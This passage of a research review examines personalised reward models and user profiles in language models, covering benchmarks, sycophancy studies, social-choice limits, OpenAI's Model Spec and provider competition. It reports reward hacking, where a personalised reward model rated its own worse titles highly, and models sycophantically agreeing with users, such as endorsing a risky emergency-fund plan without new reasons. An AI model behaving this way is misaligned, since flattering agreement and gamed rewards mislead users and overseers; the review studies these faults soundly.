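Personalisation did worse on real people's choices in PRISM. The pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of new users' choices, and the personalised ones predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%. These figures use one comparison from each of 139 users, so chance could easily move them by several points. On all the test comparisons from these users, pooled training had a smaller lead, with 64.5% against 62.7% for the best personalised method.

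A personalised model could match the pooled one by ignoring the user's data, so the methods probably relied too much on the 15 or so comparisons from each user. Rezk and colleagues also blame released code that doesn't reproduce published results, and earlier papers that left out a pooled model for comparison. Their results are good evidence against the methods as implemented, but weaker evidence against personalised rewards in general.

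To measure the responses themselves, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The model writes a title for an abstract, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how many words that title shares with the one the author chose. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt included some of the author's past choices between titles, selected for their similarity to the new task.

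| Size of language model | No adaptation | Pooled reward model | Best personalised reward model | Author's past choices in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

LoRe predicted 65.6% of authors' choices on this task and the pooled reward model predicted 85.0%, but the titles generated with each scored almost exactly the same at every size. The rewards probably had little effect on which words the language model generated.

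Putting examples in the prompt helped more as the language models got larger, which is encouraging for developers because it is also the simplest method. But an author's earlier titles may help mainly by supplying vocabulary from the same field, and a score based on shared words cannot separate that from learning the author's style. Titles are also a narrow test of personalisation, because somebody who knows nothing about an author can often tell which of two titles fits an abstract.

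Rezk and colleagues also show how an evaluation can hide these failures. When each reward model scored the titles it had helped to write, a variant of LoRe rated its own titles above the unadapted model's 96% of the time with the largest language model. But when compared with the authors' real titles, its titles scored 41.1 on average, worse than the unadapted model's 45.5. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. *One Adapts to Any* warns that personalised reward models may be especially vulnerable to it because they learn from a small amount of narrow feedback.

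A personalised reward model might work better with methods other than guided decoding. Guided decoding requires the reward model to score unfinished text, which is harder than comparing complete responses. Rezk and colleagues did not test training a policy for each user, or writing several complete responses and picking the best, which they considered too slow.

### How well a benchmark predicts results

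Developers would like to choose a reward model with a quick test instead of training a language model with each candidate. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a test with 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these requirements and one that avoided them, and the reward model has to pick the first.

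In the main test, the general-purpose models saw no information about the person, so their scores don't measure personalisation. The best existing model, Gemini 3 Flash, was still right 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic, and this rose to 98–99% when it could see the person's requirements. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal requirements overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. Human evaluators also rated the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

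The researchers tested whether benchmark scores predict results by using six general reward models in two ways. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and each also served as the reward for training that language model. Another model then judged how well the responses met each person's requirements. The benchmark's ranking of the six reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in the first test and 0.37 in the second, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

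Two older personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Even so, a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The newer benchmark gave its highest score to the reward model that performed best in both tests, but its lowest to the one that came second in both. These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that benchmark accuracy is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

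In the training test, two of the six reward models made the language model worse at meeting people's requirements. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes reward hacking more likely. The large differences between reward models in this test may therefore reflect how easily the language model can exploit them more than how well they capture personal preferences.

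### Profiles and inappropriate agreement

Information about a user can also make a model agree when it should disagree, which researchers call sycophancy. Because users are often right, the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting or qualifying.

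The study used 3,298 test messages, or probes, written for 953 synthetic personas. Each probe is designed to get the model to agree with a claim that is false, contested or impossible to verify. The probes vary in topic, in how much is at stake and in how open the user seems to disagreement. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

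The researchers gave each probe to 14 models under 13 conditions. In one condition, the model received only the probe. In others, it first received a paragraph about the persona, a paragraph about a different persona, or a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. The probes were the same each time, so the conditions differed only in the added text.

| Text before the probe | Change in inappropriate agreement |
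|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 points |
| Matching profile, then the persona's conversation | +3.53 points |
| Matching profile, then a conversation about science, maths and coding | +2.42 points |
| Conversation about a persona, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Science, maths and coding conversation only | −1.45 points |

Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so a matching profile raised the rate by roughly a third. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to how well the profile fitted the claim, not just to the presence of a profile.

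Every model became more agreeable with a matching profile, but the increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. The increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones, so on average the models weren't more careful when a mistake would matter more.

This is strong evidence that profiles can cause sycophancy. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every probe to invite agreement. Real users ask many questions that contain no doubtful claim, and their profiles are often incomplete or irrelevant to the question.

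Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether people favour agreement when they compare responses. The preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 28.4% of Chatbot Arena comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. In the Community Alignment dataset, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Agreement was often appropriate, so pooled comparisons seem to be a fairly weak source of sycophancy. Even if the average preference for agreement is near zero, some users could like flattery while others dislike it, and a personalised reward model could learn to reward flattery for those who like it.

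### Tests with real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked them for advice about ten personal conflicts.

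The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum's members had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
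| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT-5.1 shows that a model can receive information about a user without becoming noticeably more agreeable. It was still somewhat sycophantic, since it sided with the user in 41% of answers even without any context.

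Some of the increases in sycophancy have little to do with the user. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The students' own conversations raised it by about as much in the last two models. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. If they are right, a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing the instruction while keeping the profile.

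The students themselves judged a second kind of sycophancy, in which a model presents an issue from the user's point of view. They rated how closely explanations of US policies matched their political views, without knowing which explanations drew on their conversations. Conversation history made no significant difference overall. But when a student said the model had described their politics very accurately, the explanation matched their views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

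These histories are much closer to ordinary use than synthetic personas, so they are better evidence that the memories a chatbot collects can change its advice. But the ten conflicts weren't the students' own, a language model judged the advice, and all five models date from 2025. The students rated whether explanations matched their views, which doesn't show whether they found the personalised ones more useful.

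### Irrelevant details and narrower advice

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 models for other side effects. The researchers tested each model with a user profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. The profiles list ten attributes, such as age, health and profession, and come partly from Reddit posts and partly from a program that generates plausible users. All the memories are synthetic.

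Many models brought up personal details irrelevant to the question. On a scale where 100 means a model never does this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100 to 26.5 when it had a profile, while GPT-5.4 mini fell only to 97.3. Retrieved memories alone had almost no effect on either model. Profiles also lowered accuracy on maths and knowledge questions by up to 4.3%, although the right answers didn't depend on who was asking.

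Profiles also narrowed the advice that models gave. For each of 100 open-ended questions, the researchers collected every option that a model suggested to any of 50 personas, then marked which options would be useful to each persona. GPT-5.4 suggested 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. The options that models left out varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. A shorter list isn't always worse, since many people want a recommendation, but leaving out useful options because of someone's gender is harder to defend.

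In the study, scores for resisting sycophancy fell by 61.7% on average when models had information about the user. The table shows some of these scores, where 100 means complete resistance.

| Model | No information | Profile | Retrieved memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
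| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8 | 40.1 | 87.4 | 39.5 |

Retrieved memories alone did not make Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sycophantic, but a profile removed almost all its resistance. These falls are much larger than the increase in the Meta study, partly because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues had a language model compare each personalised answer with a general one and score how far the personalised answer had moved towards the user's preferences. When they reversed a user's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers they checked switched to the opposite side. This is a serious fault if the question has a neutral answer, but may be the purpose of personalisation if the user wants advice that suits them.

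Wang and colleagues recognise this problem. People who rated the answers for usefulness didn't consistently mark them down for changes that the study counts as risks. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much a profile changes a model's behaviour than of how much it harms users.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in systems that store memories of past conversations. They tested six models with four memory systems each, using 1,700 questions based on long dialogues with 20 simulated users. Every model scored lower with every memory system than without memory, by 26.2% to 61.1%.

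Part of the cause is that memory systems retrieve something even when nothing is relevant. In one test, a user whose memories are mostly about cooking asks about the difference between two web protocols. The models also gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 to 39 with the simplest memory system. The more elaborate systems, which also summarise what the user is like, generally scored lower overall.

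About half of the questions measure repetition by checking how similar a model's answers are when the same user asks related questions. Some similarity is reasonable. For example, a vegetarian user needs every dinner suggestion to be meat-free. The overall decline therefore includes both clear errors and behaviour that some users would want.

### Reducing the side effects

The easiest side effect to fix is the irrelevant use of personal details. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether the profile and memories were necessary before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options it suggested rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83% when it had no information about the user. GPT-5.4 mini's sycophancy score (higher is better) rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still less than half its score without any information.

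Other fixes make personalisation less effective. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model uses them. The stronger ones raised scores on their benchmark by up to 20%, but lowered scores by up to 8.5% on a test of the model's memory of what users have told it. The gentler ones preserved memory but raised benchmark scores by at most 6.7%.

A developer could also decide for each request whether to use the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving it out when the system should correct a factual error or disagree with the user. The system must first recognise such cases, which will be hardest when a false claim fits the user's profile well. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing the personalised answer with one written without any context, which requires generating a second answer. If only the personalised answer says that the user did nothing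 wrong, the system can warn the user or offer both answers.

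## Conflicts that personalisation leaves unresolved

Personalisation settles a disagreement by giving people different responses. This works only if nobody is affected by the responses others receive, so some conflicts would remain even if the model had perfect information about every user's preferences.

### When separate responses are enough

Suppose there are n users, and user i receives response yᵢ. In principle, a user's utility uᵢ could depend on all n responses. Personalisation removes the conflict if, for every user,

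uᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ) = vᵢ(yᵢ)

where vᵢ measures how much user i values their own response. The developer can then give each user the response with the highest vᵢ. This maximises average utility and the worst-off user's utility at the same time, so the developer no longer has to choose between averages, medians and floors. Nor does anyone have to work out how one user's points compare with another's.

The simplest way to include effects on other people is to subtract them:

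uᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ) = vᵢ(yᵢ) − (sum over other users j of cᵢ(yⱼ))

where cᵢ(yⱼ) is what user j's response costs user i. Suppose a response gives its user 3 and costs others 5 in total. It lowers total utility by 2, but a personalised model that considers only vᵢ would still produce it.

Personalisation can leave users worse off even when they all get the responses they asked for. Suppose six users each want a response of this kind, which benefits the user who gets it by 3 and harms each of the other five by 1. If all six get their response, each gains 3 and loses 5, for a total of −2. If nobody does, everyone is at 0. A user who gives up the response alone falls to −5, so nobody has a reason to change their own settings, although all six would be better off if such responses were banned for everyone. The economist Amartya Sen proved a general result of this kind in 1970. If people may have any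 preferences, no rule can always both let each person decide their own private matters and respect every preference that they all share.

Like a personalised model, a shared model ignores effects on other people if its developer trains it only on which response the reader prefers. The developer could instead ask annotators to take other people into account, but somebody must then decide which harms count. If five users are each slightly upset that a grieving stranger receives a secular reply, adding up the harms would justify banning secular replies. Most people would say that such annoyance shouldn't count, but the total doesn't distinguish it from a real injury.

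### Four requests

Answer length nearly meets the condition. In group B, three users get answers of length 1, two get answers of length 9, and none has much reason to care what the others read. The exception is text written for somebody else. A user who likes long emails may ask the model to write one to forty colleagues, who then have to read it.

Contested political questions are harder. Some users who ask whether the minimum wage should rise would like to hear the case for their own side. The answers also affect other people, who live under the laws these users vote for. Each answer has a tiny effect, but a popular assistant gives a great many, and personalised answers could leave people with fewer facts in common. A single shared answer could leave people with fewer opinions. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more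 common after people had used language models extensively.

When users hold a false belief, their choices may not even reflect what is good for them. Suppose a user thinks antibiotics cure colds and wants help persuading a doctor to prescribe them. The user would probably prefer a response that agrees to one that corrects them, but the drugs would do nothing for the cold and could have side effects. Overuse also helps resistant bacteria spread, which harms other people. A developer who learned vᵢ from this user's choices would therefore overestimate the value of agreeing and miss the harm to others.

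The condition fails completely when a user asks for help finding a former partner who has moved away to escape them. Nearly all of the harm would fall on the former partner, who may never have used the assistant and so may not appear in any preference data. Averaging, voting and welfare floors would also leave this person out unless the developer deliberately included non-users.

### What has to stay common

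Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, however well the developer knows each user:

- **Safety rules.** A rule against helping people find someone who is hiding from them protects nobody if the people it is meant to stop can switch it off.
- **The default for users with no history.** New users need a shared starting point, and some never change it.
- **Outputs that many people see.** If the five users in group B share a group chat, the assistant's summary has one length for all of them. The same is true of a school worksheet or a public notice.
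- **The decision about what may vary.** If users could decide this individually, anyone who disliked a common rule could reclassify it as a personal setting.

The developer still needs an average, a vote or a floor to settle these conflicts, and each method has the same faults here as in a shared model.

### The case for bounded personalisation

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalising everything that doesn't have to be the same for all users. Training on combined preferences aims at an "average user" who may not exist, and the mismatch gets worse as the number of features grows. For example, suppose users split 60:40 independently on formality, detail and directness. A model that follows the majority on each feature matches all three preferences for only 22% of users, and none for 6%.

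Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to RLHF, and uses it to support a looser claim that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. That is true, but it applies equally to combining people's views about where the limits of personalisation should lie.

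The paper sets those limits by asking whom a behaviour affects. Effects that are mainly internal to the user, such as those of style and tone, may vary. Behaviour with external effects must stay the same for everyone, whatever a user prefers. This gives three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
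| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

These categories handle three of the four requests sensibly. Length can vary, the antibiotics user gets accurate information, and the person looking for a former partner gets no help. The political question falls into the middle category, where Gârbacea asks for transparency, user control and some exposure to other views. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would maximise users' satisfaction subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Somebody has to set that minimum and decide which viewpoints count towards it, so the hardest of the four cases again depends on a common decision.

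If the developer knew everyone's preferences exactly, personalisation would benefit minorities without making the majority worse off, as Gârbacea says it does. But the methods tested so far often estimate preferences poorly, and the pooled reward model predicted new PRISM users' choices better than every personalised one.

### How well the replies work

One objection the paper considers is that a separate model for each of billions of users would be too expensive. Gârbacea replies that small adapters are cheap, and that one system, S-LoRA, serves thousands of them at once on one graphics processor. This is a good answer on computing costs, especially since many preferences fit in a few lines of text. Gârbacea's reply about limited data on new users is weaker. It points to methods that learn from a few examples and treats the problem as one of engineering. Better engineering can reduce the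 number of questions a new user has to answer, but the model still needs a default before the user answers the first one.

Another objection is that if everyone's assistant behaves differently, nobody can audit it or hold its developer to a common standard. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because style can vary while accuracy and safety stay fixed. That is right in principle, but adding a profile to the prompt can change things that were supposed to stay fixed. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, profiles lowered accuracy on maths and knowledge questions and led models to leave out useful advice in ways that varied with gender. Common standards are still possible with bounded personalisation, but they are harder to verify, because an auditor would have to test the fixed rules with many different profiles. Twenty yes-or-no preferences already give more than a million combinations,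 so the auditor could check only a sample.

Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is the least convincing. Critics worry that a system with a detailed profile of someone can predict which arguments and emotional appeals will work on that person. Gârbacea answers that making everyone use a system built for the majority is also manipulation, "operating through homogenization". But a default that suits the majority doesn't exploit anyone's individual weaknesses, and even if it is flawed, that doesn't make personalisation safe.

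The paper's practical proposals are a better reply. It proposes letting users see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them, and having testers try to provoke harmful adaptations. These measures would help users who notice a problem and dislike it, but would do much less for those who enjoy being flattered or whose preferences have gradually shifted towards what suits the company.

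### Bringing disagreement to the user's attention

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to something that a successful personalised model might do. Suppose an assistant agrees with every user about the minimum wage. Across all its conversations it expresses the full range of opinion, but no individual user ever hears a view other than their own. The authors conclude that an assistant can respect many values only if disagreement stays visible within each conversation. They ask for three kinds of behaviour:

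- **Scoping:** the model says when the view it is giving is only one of several reasonable ones.
- **Signalling:** when a user's claim conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views, the model points out the conflict.
- **Repair:** the model changes its position because of new evidence or arguments, and not because the user insists.

In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model explains why an emergency fund should be stable and easy to withdraw. The user replies that this is too cautious and asks the model to confirm the plan, and the model says that going ahead makes sense. The authors count this change as capitulation because the user has given no new reason.

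Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 such conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. When a model revised its position, human coders judged the change to be principled in 18% of cases for Claude and 11% for GPT-4o.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A third of the prompts start from a broadly correct claim, so moving towards the user may sometimes be an improvement. The coders also had to record capitulation whenever the reason for a change was unclear. Separately, the paper's overall score multiplies marks for scoping, signalling and repair, so an answer without scoping scores 0. Only 11.6% of Claude's second answers included scoping, which should limit its average score to 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21.

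The argument doesn't depend on the test, and it is strongest for the political question and the false belief. Telling users about other views reduces the harm that personalised answers do to society, without giving everyone the same answer. The argument is weaker for matters of taste, because a user who likes short answers gains nothing from hearing that others prefer long ones. Describing other views also helps little when an assistant has to act. In a dispute about a shared family calendar, a model can describe both sides, but it must still either move the appointment or leave it.

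Gârbacea also wants users to encounter diverse views, so the two papers differ less over the goal than over what a model should do when a user objects. If someone says they are tired of counterarguments, a model that follows preferences would drop them, while Vishwarupe and colleagues would not count annoyance as a reason to drop them. They admit that "principled" needs a definition too. Under a strict standard, only published research might count as a reason for changing position, while under a looser one, personal experience or a moral tradition might also count. They suggest reporting a range of judgements, stating which standard a score uses, or matching the judges to the people who will use the model. Each option brings back the problem of combining different people's standards.

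### Fixed rules, defaults and user settings

OpenAI's public rules for its models, the Model Spec, show how one company divides what is common from what is personal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that determines which instruction applies when several conflict. The user's freedom depends on the level of the rule:

| Level | Examples | What can change it |
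|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | No help with making a bomb | Nothing a user or app builder says |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level defaults | Tone, style | An explicit instruction or hints from context |

The distinction between the two kinds of default is useful for personalisation. A model may infer from past conversations that someone likes short answers, but it should not infer that they want a different version of the facts. OpenAI's reason is that users should be able to see such a change. Following this rule reliably would prevent much of the sycophancy that user profiles cause.

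Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone, whereas OpenAI lets a user explicitly ask for a different factual stance. OpenAI's rule makes sense for a novelist who wants a character to defend a flat Earth. It is riskier for the user with the cold, who might tell the assistant to stop contradicting them about antibiotics.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are still weak defaults.

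KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the Model Spec's detailed rules about style so that style would depend more on users' preferences. By Mowshowitz's account, new guidance on memories and other context says a model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. The guidance is meant to prevent mistakes like the one in which stored preferences about parties spoiled a search for a cat's present. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

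Another change is that controlling the side effects of a model's actions, once a hard rule, is now a user-level principle, which users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes little practical difference, because of what users could already authorise. However, side effects often fall on other people, and by Gârbacea's test, behaviour that affects others should not depend on one user's instructions. The remaining hard rules cover the most serious harms.

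Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue, with the Spec, which emphasises principles and rules of action. A model that relies on judgement may handle unforeseen conflicts better, but explicit levels make it easier for users to see which behaviour they can change.

Both documents leave open who should decide where the limits lie. OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback mechanisms, including "collective alignment", and that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and people from across the company approve the final text. The public can therefore influence what may vary, but the company makes the final decision.

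### What competition between providers can do

Users who dislike one company's choices can switch to another's model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask when switching is enough to serve users with different preferences, even if no provider shares any user's goals. In their setup, each provider wants to influence what users do. The providers first commit to how their AI models will converse. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to its model and takes an action.

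Suppose two drug companies offer AI models that advise doctors, and each patient needs either drug A or drug B. A company gains 2 when a doctor prescribes its drug to a patient who needs it, 1 when the doctor prescribes it to a patient who doesn't, and 0 when the doctor prescribes the rival's drug. Each company wants every patient to get its own drug. But their combined gain is 2 for every correct prescription and 1 for every wrong one, so it increases with the number of correct prescriptions, which the doctor also wants to maximise.

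This example satisfies a condition that the authors call Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

1. Each provider's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action.
2. Each user's utility equals a weighted sum of the providers' terms for that user, plus a constant. The weights can't be negative.

If providers can personalise their models, every user does at least as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information common to all the providers. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs unchanged.

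To see why, suppose one doctor does worse in equilibrium than they would with a perfectly aligned model. Either company could offer this doctor that model, and the doctor would switch to it without affecting any other doctor. In equilibrium, neither company gains from making this offer, so their combined gain from the doctor can't rise either. But their combined gain is the doctor's utility plus a constant, and switching raises the doctor's utility. This is a contradiction, so no doctor can do worse in equilibrium.

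The condition rules out some obvious cases. If each company gained 1 from any sale of its drug, whether or not the patient needed it, the combined gain would always be 1, regardless of whether the prescription was correct. The theorem allows for approximate matches, but the guarantee shrinks by twice the largest error. If the doctor's utility were 1 for a correct prescription and 0 for a wrong one, the best match here would be off by 0.5, so the guarantee would shrink by 1 and nothing would be left of it.

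Personalisation matters because a provider with a single public model can't inform one user without informing everyone. Suppose provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 makes no choice, and provider 2 has the same gains with the users swapped. The two users have the same goals, so a public model that helps one also helps the other. Both providers stay silent, because silence gives each of them 2/3 and informing both users gives at most 1/3. With personalised models, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2. Both users would gain, and each provider would get 1/3.

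Public models can also serve users well, but only under stricter conditions. This is guaranteed, for instance, if each provider's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities and the providers can reveal everything they know. Even then, a new user with different preferences can undermine the guarantee for existing users, which can't happen when models are personalised.

Collina and colleagues tested how well the conditions fit survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of several models matched a group's answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as the researchers added models. Very conservative respondents were the hardest political group to match. The results show that models differ enough to cover a range of opinions, but not that companies' commercial interests meet the condition, because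 the models in the test weren't competing for anyone.

The theorem also assumes that users interpret what they hear correctly and choose the provider that serves them best. A user who mistakes flattery for good advice might choose the wrong one. More importantly, each user's utility depends only on that user's own action and the facts, so the model excludes effects on third parties. Competition could make those effects worse. In the example with six users, a provider that refused to give the response worth 3 to its user would lose customers to a rival that supplied it, and all six users would end up at −2. To prevent this, a rule against such responses would have to bind every provider.
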